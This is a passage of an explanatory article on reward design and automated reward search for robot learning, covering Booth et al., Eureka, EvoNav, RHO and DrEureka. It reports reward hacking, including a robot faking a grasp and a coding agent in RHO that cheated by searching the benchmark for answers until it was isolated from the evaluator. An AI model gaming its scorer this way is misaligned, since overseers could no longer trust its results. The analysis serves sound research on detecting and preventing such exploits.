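A mistake in the last term can change which behavior gets the most reward. Suppose the potential is 10 while a robot has its hands on a package and 0 otherwise, and a delivery earns 1 and ends the run. The code resets the potential to zero on delivery but not when time runs out. Without discounting, a robot that delivers the package gets a total of 1, while a robot that holds it until time runs out gets 10.

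The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the robot with different estimates of each action's value. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, but a bad one starts the robot with wrong estimates, and training may end before the robot corrects them.

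According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid running, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler shaping that lacks this guarantee and can change which policy is best.

### A grasp that only looked like one

The theorem takes the original reward as given. If the original reward checks for delivery and gives a thrown package the same score as a pushed one, the shaped reward will too.

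Learning the reward from people doesn't remove this problem. In the experiments behind OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person repeatedly watched two short clips of a robot and picked the better one. A program fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the robot on it. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. There was no faulty line of code to correct, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which dealt with this particular trick.

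The method did well on a different task, teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied backward rotation by a factor that depended mainly on height. The hand-written reward also worked, but they found the resulting flip much less elegant.

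### What trial and error does to a reward

Most people write a reward by training a robot on a first attempt, looking at the result and adjusting the numbers. The 92% figure that Ma and colleagues cite is 22 of 24 respondents to a survey in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023).

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, in which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

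Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the true measure. They then changed the learning algorithm's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07. Ties aside, this means that two rewards picked at random kept their order about 53.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Changing the learning rate instead gave a correlation of 0.11. With 107 rewards and four different algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. A designer who tunes a reward until one algorithm does well may get a reward that suits only that algorithm.

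Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each score was an average over only ten agents. The score was the total number of steps without hunger during training, and one reward scored 232,055 with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another called A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 runs each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap is still large, but the original figures exaggerated it, as one would expect of an example chosen for its extreme scores. Because the scores cover all of training, a low one may also mean that the agent learned slowly rather than that it ended up with a bad policy.

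In the second part of the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. Every available algorithm could learn from the true measure, but 97% of participants shaped their rewards anyway. More than half (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Most of these mistakes would have been hard to spot in an easy layout. The rewards were valid in 83% of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

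One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. These values seem to rank the states sensibly, but if the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in that participant's grid, the best policy under this reward is never to eat. Even if the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty and eats for ten steps, it earns about 2.7 on the way there and 10 while eating, then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. That totals 3.7 points over 28 steps, while staying at the water and drinking earns about 8.4 in the same time.

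Most participants (83%) reasoned by rating individual states, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

They also found overfitting in 15 (68%) of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layout. This figure is less convincing because it counts anyone who had earlier tried a reward that beat their final choice by a set margin on at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the final choice was better on the other two.

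Hungry Thirsty is far simpler than any robot task, and it has a true measure that anyone can compute, so the mistakes people made in it are hard to blame on complicated physics or vague goals. Automated methods usually search for a reward first and then hold it fixed while tuning everything else. Booth and colleagues suspect that searching for the reward and the other settings together would work better.

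### Checking published driving rewards

Rewards that researchers have had time to refine can have serious faults too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote them, and devised eight sanity checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the others is a warning.

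| Sanity check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| Preference order | A worse trip scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores well despite an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 failed |
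| Learnable loophole | The policy behaves badly and the reward pays for it | One subtle case, no catastrophic ones |
| Missing attribute | Nothing in the reward measures an outcome people care about | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to help the learner | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or task definition | 9 of 10 |

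Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail clearly used reward shaping. The shaping terms rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One paper's reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the main reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

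The preference check needs no training. Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. A reward can easily favour the crash by mistake. For example, if a car earns 1 point per metre on a one-kilometre route and loses 100 for a crash (invented numbers), crashing halfway earns 400 and staying parked earns 0.

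A bigger penalty puts the two trips in the right order, but it may still be far too small. Suppose a successful trip scores 1, staying parked 0 and a crash −9. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the probability of success $p$ satisfies

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot (-9) = 0$$

which gives $p = 0.9$, or nine successful trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 95 km. The reward favours driving over staying parked for any car that does better than this.

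Knox and colleagues compared the nine published rewards with a rough estimate of the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would score higher by driving than by not driving.

One of the nine rewards behind these results was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so their sums describe the task as written and may differ from what the learning algorithm maximised. Small penalties also have a practical purpose. A car that has just started training crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

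They found no car that drove in circles for reward, and they suspect this is because designers work by trial and error and would change the reward if they saw that behavior. Watching the car is a reasonable way to catch obvious failures, but it is much less likely to reveal that a reward tolerates a crash every 95 km, especially if the designer watches only a few short drives.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers autonomous driving, found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards and called for an automatic one. It argues that checking by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour is impractical in domains as complex as driving. Everyone can think of a crash, so it is easy to compare its reward with that of a parked car. But a designer who has never imagined the robot flipping a brick has no reason to work out what reward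 a flip would earn.

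## How does an automated search find a reward?

A search program can reject a reward that leads a robot to flip a brick without predicting this behavior in advance, provided that flipping gets a bad fitness score. The winning reward can look very different from the fitness score used to select it, often for good reason.

### Why the best reward can differ from the fitness score

Singh and colleagues worked with the original version of Hungry Thirsty, the grid world that Booth and colleagues later used to study human designers. Fitness is again the number of steps without hunger, here over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, so drinking adds nothing to it directly. The most direct way to turn this into a reward is to give one value for not being hungry and another for everything else. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and many of them beat the best direct one. This one came first:

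| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The gap between −0.05 and −0.01 is a small penalty for thirst. An agent with a direct reward gets nothing for drinking until it has walked to the food and eaten, so it takes a long time to learn that drinking is useful. The penalty makes drinking worthwhile at once. Every reward that beat the best direct one had a penalty of this kind, but the size mattered a lot. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and agents with too strong an incentive to avoid thirst didn't eat often enough. (The higher reward for eating while thirsty probably means little, since the agent is hungry nearly all the time.)

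Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, attributes the advantage to the learner's limits. If a learner could maximise any reward perfectly, its designer could do no better than to use their own measure of success as the reward (the direct reward). Real learners run out of time, plan only a few steps ahead or rely on a crude model of the world, and a different reward can compensate. For example, a designer can penalise an agent for entering areas that its model predicts badly. Sorg also points out that if the direct reward is among the candidates, the best candidate is guaranteed to score at least as well. This guarantee covers only the fitness score and assumes that the search measures fitness accurately.

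One of Sorg's examples is a grid world with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1, but the agent can catch a fish only by carrying a worm to it uneaten. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of different lengths. The best rewards produced agents that ate almost nothing but worms in lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, and agents that fished in lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps, so in a short life the agent did better by eating worms. The best reward can therefore depend on the time available for learning, even when the designer's wishes stay the same. A reward fitted to one learner may be a poor choice for a better one, much as Booth and colleagues found when they changed the learning algorithm.

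Another grid world has two boxes that may contain food. An agent has to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escapes. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe a version in which the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward they found looks odd. It gives a hungry agent −0.01 when a box is half open and −0.05 when neither is, so the agent spends the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When food appears, this agent has already learned to open boxes, while an agent with a direct reward only then starts to learn that opening them leads to food.

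If that experiment had ended at step 10,000, it would have looked just like reward hacking, because the agent was improving its reward by fiddling with empty boxes while its fitness stayed at zero. A mismatch between reward and fitness is therefore not an error in itself, even when one improves for part of training and the other doesn't.

Potential-based rewards, the safe kind of shaping from the 1999 theorem, leave the best policy unchanged, but their definition doesn't depend on what a particular learner finds hard. Sorg found learners and environments for which even the best potential-based reward was worse than the best reward overall. A search that allows any reward can find these better ones, but without the theorem's guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

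### Searches before language models

Singh and colleagues tried every combination on a list. That works for four numbers, but a reward with ten terms and ten possible weights for each has ten billion combinations, each of which needs a training run.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming instead. Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs, scores them, makes altered copies of the good ones and repeats. Here each program was a reward function, written in a language that can express any computable function, and its score was again the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. With the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, the evolved reward scored higher than the best reward from the exhaustive search, because its values weren't limited to a fixed list.

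The search also had to find which variables the reward programs should use. When Niekum added the agent's position as an input, the search improved more slowly than the two-input version until about the tenth generation, then overtook it. Adding two or four random numbers as meaningless inputs slowed the search only a little. That is encouraging for robots, whose simulators expose hundreds of variables, but Hungry Thirsty is a very small test. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), a fuller paper, also reports signs that the method could scale.

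In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues at Google (2018) took a more restricted approach for real robots. They wrote the terms of the reward by hand and used a search to choose the weights. The reward for driving to a goal had six terms, covering elapsed time, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, distance from obstacles and arrival. The fitness score measured whether the robot reached the goal. The search trained 1,000 simulated robots, 100 at a time, over 12 days.

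A person would not write down the winning weights. The robot loses 0.446 at each time step and 0.12 for a collision, and it gains 16.1 on arrival. It also gains 0.67 at every step for each metre between it and the nearest obstacle, which gives it a steady reason to keep away from walls even though a collision is penalised less than one extra time step. The weights worked together in training, so reading any one of them separately as a statement of what the designers wanted would be misleading.

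In the training environment, the searched reward scored 0.90, compared with 0.54 for a hand-tuned one. The gap was much smaller in three unfamiliar buildings, where the success rates were 89% for the searched reward and 86.5% for the hand-tuned one. The robots differed more clearly in how they moved. The hand-tuned policy kept switching between forward and reverse and twirled as it went, although the robot's sensor didn't cover the area behind it. The searched policy drove smoothly forwards. The fitness score counted arrivals and didn't measure smoothness, but twirling made failures more likely, so the search still selected against it.

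Two choices in this search deserve more scrutiny than they seem to have received. A second task was to follow a path, and its fitness score was the share of waypoints the robot reached. The search could also tune how close the robot had to get for a waypoint to count. By the published formula, the fitness score uses the same distance, so the search could raise the score by increasing it. After choosing the reward, Chiang and colleagues ran another search for the best neural network and ranked the networks by how much of the new reward they collected, instead of by goals or waypoints reached. Neither choice seems to have done harm here. The search selected a distance of 37 cm, and the path-following robot succeeded 98.7% of the time in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 88.3% for the hand-tuned one.

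Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same method to four standard simulated tasks. They compared a simple fitness score, distance travelled or height reached, with the benchmark's standard return, a hand-weighted sum of several aims. On the hardest task, making a humanoid travel as far as possible, searching over rewards with one of the two learning algorithms they tried took it nearly six times as far as tuning that algorithm's settings did. The simple score mostly gave results comparable to the standard one, which suggests that designers can often skip the careful weighting.

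However, the two fitness scores led to different behaviour when the humanoid had to stand up. With the standard return as the score, it jumped and fell over in a loop. With height as the score, it rose steadily to just above kneeling and stayed there. Neither behaviour is standing up, and nobody could have learned that from the scores alone.

### How Eureka writes a reward

A search over weights can only combine terms that somebody has already thought of. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in October 2023, has a language model, in their case GPT-4, write the terms as well.

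The program first gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that computes what the robot observes. This code shows which variables exist, such as the positions of the fingertips or the velocity of the torso, and the program instructs GPT-4 not to invent others. The prompt doesn't include the code for the fitness score. The rest of the prompt is general advice on writing rewards, with no hints about the particular task.

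GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently. Some crash, but if half of all attempts crashed, all 16 would fail in only about one in 65,000 batches. In every environment Ma and colleagues used, at least one of the first 16 ran. The program trains a policy on each working reward, always with the same learning algorithm and settings, and carries the reward with the best fitness score into the next round.

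Next comes written feedback, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. Because a fitness score alone doesn't show which part of a reward is at fault, Eureka asks for reward functions that report each of their components separately, and the program records these values at intervals during training. Suppose a humanoid's reward has a speed term and a posture term. The feedback might list the speed term climbing from 0.1 to 2.5 while the posture term stays at 0.98 throughout (the numbers are invented). It also contains the fitness scores and some rules of thumb:

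- If the success rate is always near zero, rewrite the whole reward.
- If a component hardly changes, training can't improve it as written, so rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
- If a component is much larger than the others, scale it down.

In this example, GPT-4 might make the posture term more sensitive to small changes. It writes 16 new versions of the best reward, and the cycle repeats. Each new batch builds only on the latest best reward and its feedback, because a language model can process a limited amount of text at once. A full search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task in case one started badly, producing up to 400 candidate rewards per task. Training so many policies is practical only because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors and can speed up training up to a thousandfold.

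When Ma and colleagues reduced the feedback to the fitness score alone, performance on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6% on average, and by much more for the more complicated robots. Working in rounds also helped, as two rounds of 16 attempts did better than a single batch of 32 first attempts.

### What Eureka's results measure

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 in which a pair of robot hands manipulates objects. Each task came with a reward function written by the researchers who designed the task. Eureka's rewards outperformed these expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

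The 83% seems to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka beat or matched the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, and 24 out of 29 is 83%. Scores on the Isaac Gym tasks come in different units, so Ma and colleagues normalised them:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{F_{\text{method}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{\lvert F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{sparse}} \rvert}$$

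$F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the result of training directly on the fitness score. The expert reward has a normalised score of 1 by definition. If direct training produced a running speed of 1, the expert reward produced 5 and Eureka's reward produced 7, Eureka's normalised score would be (7 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1.5.

The experts had an advantage in the comparison because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. Eureka also had one, because it picked its winner from hundreds of candidates by the same fitness score that decided the comparison. Choosing the top result from so many training runs also favours lucky ones. Ma and colleagues partly corrected for this by training five policies on each final reward and averaging the results. They scored each run at its best point instead of its last, which overrates a reward whose policy peaks and then gets worse, but they treated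 the expert rewards the same way.

Everything then depends on what the fitness scores measured. Ma and colleagues list all 29 of them, and these are typical:

| Task | What the description asks for | What the fitness score checks |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Distance gained at each step |
| Cartpole | Keep a pole upright on a cart | How long the run lasts |
| Quadcopter | Reach a fixed position and hover near it | Distance from the position |
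| Swing cup | Hold a cup with two hands and swing it | Cup within 45° of a target rotation |
| Grasp and place | Pick up an object and put it in a bucket | Object within 20 cm of the bucket |
| Kettle | Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | Kettle's spout within 5 cm of the bucket |

Some of these scores are close to the task, but the kettle score isn't. The simulator uses small balls as water, but the score doesn't count how many land in the bucket, so a robot can succeed by bringing the spout to the bucket without ever tipping the kettle. The task descriptions have problems too. For the DoorCloseInward task, GPT-4 received the benchmark's official description, which asks for a closed door to be opened. "Better than human experts" here means better at raising these scores. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness score may not fully match what people want, and they tried replacing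 it with human comments for one running task.

The reward and the fitness score weren't fully separate in two tasks, where a hand has to turn an object to one target orientation after another. The fitness score counted the targets the hand reached, and the expert rewards included a bonus for each one. Ma and colleagues added the same bonus to Eureka's rewards to keep the comparison fair.

They also measured the correlation between Eureka's rewards and the expert ones on the Isaac Gym tasks. Most were only weakly correlated, and the correlation was weaker on harder tasks. A few of Eureka's rewards were negatively correlated with the expert rewards and still scored much better than them. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are further from the best reward on hard tasks, which leaves more room for something different. The Hungry Thirsty results make this plausible. But a reward that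 exploits a weakness in the fitness score would also differ from the expert reward and score well, so we can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

Human input still improved the results. When Ma and colleagues started the search from an expert's reward instead of from nothing, the resulting reward beat both the expert's and ordinary Eureka's on every task they tried, even where the expert's reward was poor. Their explanation is that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. The most striking demonstration, in which a simulated hand learned to spin a pen through many cycles, also relied on a training plan designed by people. The hand first practiced turning the pen to random orientations, and without that stage it didn't complete a single cycle.

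### Cheaper ways to score a candidate

Later systems keep Eureka's loop, but some change how they judge the candidates. *REvolve* (2024), which evolves rewards for self-driving cars with GPT-4, calculates its fitness score from human feedback. Other systems, including those of Lee and colleagues and the Gran Turismo team, have a model assess the behaviour. Most of the rest still use numbers from the simulator and try to use fewer training runs.

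*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that has to cross a crowd without hitting anyone. Its search has three stages, each with a different fitness score.

No training takes place in the first stage. The program has a stored collection of trajectories, some good and some bad, and a simple rule for ranking them, which puts reaching the goal first, then progress towards it, then collisions. Each candidate reward also ranks the trajectories, by how much total reward each one would have earned. The candidate's score is the average agreement between the two rankings:

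$$S(R) = \underset{j}{\text{mean}}\ \underset{f}{\text{mean}}\ \rho\left(a_{jf},\ b_{jf}(R)\right)$$

Here $a_{jf}$ is the rule's ranking of the trajectories at frame $f$ of scenario $j$, $b_{jf}(R)$ is the candidate reward's ranking of the same trajectories, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The program averages $\rho$ over the frames of each scenario and then over the scenarios. For example, if the rule ranks a trajectory that reaches the goal first, one that gets halfway second and one that hits someone last, a reward that swaps the first two gets 0.5. Scoring a whole generation takes minutes on an ordinary processor, so the language model can alter and combine rewards over many generations.

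In the second stage, the program briefly trains a small policy on each surviving reward and measures several aspects of its behaviour. The language model uses these measurements to adjust the rewards, then ranks them by weighing all the measurements together, so its judgement serves as the fitness score in this stage. The program runs full training only in the third stage, for a few rounds.

The first stage can test a reward only on behaviour already in the collection, but a robot may learn other behaviour during training. The later stages exist partly to make up for this, although a short training run with a small network may also miss an exploit that a full-sized policy would find.

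Zhao and colleagues compared their result with a hand-written reward, with Eureka and with CARD, another language-model search that filters candidates before training. These are the figures for crowds whose members behave in varied ways:

| Source of the reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Intrusion time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (CrowdNav++) | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2 |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3 |
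| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2 |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7 |

EvoNav's robot reached its goal most often and collided least. Eureka did worse than the hand-written reward, so its success against experts in Isaac Gym doesn't carry over to every kind of task. However, Zhao and colleagues ran the comparison, and Eureka's developers might have got better results with it.

The last column shows how much of the time the robot gets in the way of people walking nearby, so lower is better. Here, however, all three searches did worse than the hand-written reward, and EvoNav's ratio was nearly double. With more uniform crowds, EvoNav's ratio was almost three times that of the hand-written reward, 8.9 against 3.1. Zhao and colleagues class this as a secondary metric, and the ranking rule in their first stage leaves it out. Cutting closer to people but rarely touching them may be an acceptable trade,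 but nobody had clearly asked for it.

### Coding agents that run the loop

In Eureka, the language model only writes text, and a fixed program around it does the training and scoring. A coding agent can also edit files, run the simulator, read the error messages and try again. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) gives such an agent a robotics task and lets it work this way through many generations.

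Their agent writes the robot's control program directly instead of searching for a reward. The program is a set of files that combine ready-made routines for seeing, grasping and moving, and it is produced without reinforcement learning. The fitness score used to select finished programs is the benchmark's shaped reward, which would normally guide policy training. A new version can replace an earlier one only if it earns more of this reward than its parent on a small sample of tasks. The search also keeps any program that is the best so far on at least one test case, even if its average is poor, because most lines of development turned out to be dead ends and the eventual winner came from one of the few that weren't.

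The evolved programs succeeded in 45% of 3,000 trials on a set of perturbed pick-and-place tasks. The best earlier system of this type succeeded in about 18% and needed a language model to correct its code during each trial. On another benchmark, Robosuite, the evolved programs reached 70%, slightly above the previous record of 68.3%, set by a system that also needed such corrections.

In early attempts, however, the coding agent cheated. Elmaaroufi and colleagues had to prevent it from searching the benchmark for answers, for example, so they separated the agent, the simulator and the scoring program. The agent can still run trial programs and see the results, but it cannot access the simulator's hidden state or the evaluator's inner workings. Any reward search run by a coding agent needs this kind of barrier built in deliberately, whereas Eureka avoided the problem almost by accident because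 GPT-4 had no tools and never saw the fitness code.

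## Why can reward search make the problem worse?

A reward search can pick a bad reward even when a coding agent can't access the scoring program. A policy can get a high fitness score because it does the task well or because the score overrates it, and trying more candidates turns up more policies of both kinds.

### Selection favours error

Suppose each policy's fitness score is its true quality plus some measurement error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any given score is then error. A policy picked at random has no error on average, but the winner of a search has a high score, so it usually has a large error in its favour.

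The middle columns of this table show average results for the winning candidate. The last column covers a separate case in which each candidate has a 1% chance of leading to a policy that exploits the score, for example by throwing a package to pass a delivery check.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 15% |
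| 80 | 3.43 | 1.72 | 55% |
| 400 | 4.20 | 2.10 | 98% |

Eureka generates 16 candidates in each round and 80 in a full search, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, for a total of 400. With ordinary noise, a longer search still finds a better winner, whose true quality rises from 1.25 after 16 candidates to 2.10 after 400. But the amount by which the score overstates that quality also rises from 1.25 to 2.10, so an engineer who takes the winning score at face value is further off after a longer search.

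Exploits can do more damage than noise. Suppose the score is exact for honest candidates, but an exploit outscores all of them and has a true quality of −1. If $m_n$ is the average quality of the best of $n$ honest candidates, the winner's expected quality is

$$0.99^n\, m_n - (1 - 0.99^n)$$

This comes to 1.36 for 16 candidates, 0.53 for 80 and −0.93 for 400. The winning score rises all the way, while the longest search does worse than choosing a candidate at random. (Heavy-tailed error can also spoil a long search, by pulling the winner's true quality back towards the average.)

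The 1% rate is invented, and real searches do not draw their candidates independently. All 16 candidates in Eureka's first round come from the same prompt, so they may well share a mistake. Suppose a misleading task description made every candidate exploit the score on one task in a hundred, and no candidate did so on the other 99. The average rate would still be 1%, but trying more candidates would not raise the chance of finding an exploit on a randomly chosen task above 1%.

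Later rounds can make the problem worse because Eureka builds each batch on the latest winner. Once an exploit wins a round, the next 16 candidates are edits of it, guided by feedback in which it looks like a success. Starting five separate searches protects against a bad start, but Eureka picks the final winner by the same fitness score, so a single search that found an exploit can decide the result.

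Some searches differ more from independent draws than others. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reanalysed logged searches in mathematics and systems optimisation and found that independently drawn candidates often did as well as evolved ones while using far fewer tokens, the units of text used to measure language-model use. For Eureka's robot tasks, though, two rounds did better than one large batch.

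### Do winning rewards hold up?

Eureka scores each candidate reward on a single training run to save computation, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores noisier. If the winning rewards scored well partly by luck, they should do worse when used for training again.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran a test of this kind. They compared Eureka with their own reward search, LEARN-Opt, on five simulated tasks. During a search, every training run used the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They ran each search ten times, then trained new policies on each winning reward, once with the search's seed and four times with new ones. These are the averages for four of the tasks:

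| Task and measure | LEARN-Opt, search seed | LEARN-Opt, new seeds | Eureka, search seed | Eureka, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Ant: forward speed | 6.27 | 5.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 4.93 | 4.46 | 4.14 | 3.99 |
| Cabinet: share of time with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

LEARN-Opt's rewards did worse with new seeds on all four tasks, and their success rate on the cabinet task fell by more than half. Cardenoso and Caarls suggest that these rewards overfit the seed used in the search. The evidence for the effect is mixed, though, because Eureka's rewards did worse on only two of the four tasks and did better on the fifth task, balancing a pole. Results also varied a lot between searches (the standard deviation of the ant's speed was above 2 for both systems), so some of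 these differences are probably due to chance.

This kind of luck doesn't matter if the engineers only want a policy, because a lucky training run still produces a robot that runs fast, and they can keep it. Cardenoso and Caarls tested each policy from 128 random starting states, so a good result there doesn't depend on one lucky start. The luck matters when someone reuses the reward, for example to train again with different physics. Retraining is also a poor defence against exploits, because a robot that learns to throw the package may well learn to throw it with every seed, and the delivery check will pass it every time.

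### What the score leaves out

A search can keep some properties that its fitness score doesn't measure. For example, the navigation search by Chiang and colleagues selected against twirling because it led to failures. The search is more likely to remove a property that lowers the score. If a penalty on motor force makes a robot gentler but slightly slower, a search that scores speed will prefer the same reward without the penalty. This may have happened in EvoNav, where the crowd-crossing robot got in people's way more than the one with a hand-written reward, because the first-stage ranking didn't consider whether the robot got in people's way.

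This is a serious problem for real hardware. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka*, a follow-up to Eureka, that Eureka treats the simulator as if it were the place where the robot will work. In a simulator, a robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, since nothing overheats or breaks. They argue that this pushes the search towards rewards without safety terms, such as a penalty on torque. Adding these terms by hand afterwards is awkward, because a term that is too large can make the robot hardly move.

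They tested this on the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints. Its task was to walk forward at 2 metres per second, and the search used this fitness score, where $v_t$ is the forward speed at step $t$:

$$F = \sum_t \exp\left(-\frac{(v_t - 2.0)^2}{0.25}\right)$$

The formula includes only speed, so the robot's posture, joint forces and leg movements matter only if they affect its speed or how long the run lasts.

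Ma and colleagues gave one search only the task description. They gave the other a safety instruction as well, explaining that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with a torso height of about 0.34 metres, a level body and smooth leg movements that stay away from the joint limits. They then trained policies on the winning rewards and timed the real robot on a five-metre track. The full DrEureka method added domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physics during training so that a policy also works outside the simulator.

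| Source of the reward | Domain randomisation | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | No | 1.83 | 0.0 |
| Eureka, with safety instruction | No | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Human design | Yes, chosen by people | not given | 1.32 |
| Full DrEureka, average of 16 versions | Yes, chosen by GPT-4 | not given | 1.66 |

In simulation, the robot without the safety instruction was faster, but it dragged its hip and three of its feet along the ground. On the real track, it fell on its face at the starting line. The fitness score clearly favoured this robot. A robot moving at a steady 1.83 metres per second earns about 0.89 per step, compared with about 0.70 at 1.70 metres per second.

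The two reward functions explain much of the difference. Without the safety instruction, the winning reward was the sum of a speed term and two small penalties, one for jerky actions and one for turning motion. It had no term for height or posture, so nothing directly discouraged the robot from dragging itself along. With the instruction, the winning reward multiplied five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. Each term is at most 1, so a robot can't make up for bad posture with speed. A torso 10 cm too low reduces the reward by 39%, and a single joint beyond its limit reduces it to zero for that step.

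The experiment is convincing evidence that a reward can score best in simulation and fail completely on hardware. It is weaker evidence that selection caused the failure. The two searches used the same fitness score and differed only in their prompts, and the search with the safety instruction kept its safety terms even though the score did not directly reward them. The first search may have had few candidates with good safety terms from the start. Researchers could test the selection explanation directly by comparing how often safety terms appear in each round's candidates with how often they appear in the winners. Each of the two Eureka rows is also based on only one winning reward, trained with three seeds.

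In another DrEureka task, the search made a safety term stronger. The robot had to balance on a yoga ball, and the fitness score measured only how long it stayed on. In the published example, GPT-4 weighted smooth movement at 0.1 in its first reward, 0.5 in its second and 1.0 in its final one, which also included a penalty for large actions. The prompt included a request for safety, but smooth movement probably also helps a robot stay on a ball, so removing the term would not have raised the score.

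A search can also keep a term but make it insignificant. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet drawer, which Ma and colleagues show as an example of a reward negatively correlated with the expert's, adds two terms for gripping the handle to one for opening the drawer. The gripping terms are worth at most 1 each. The opening term is

$$e^{20x}$$

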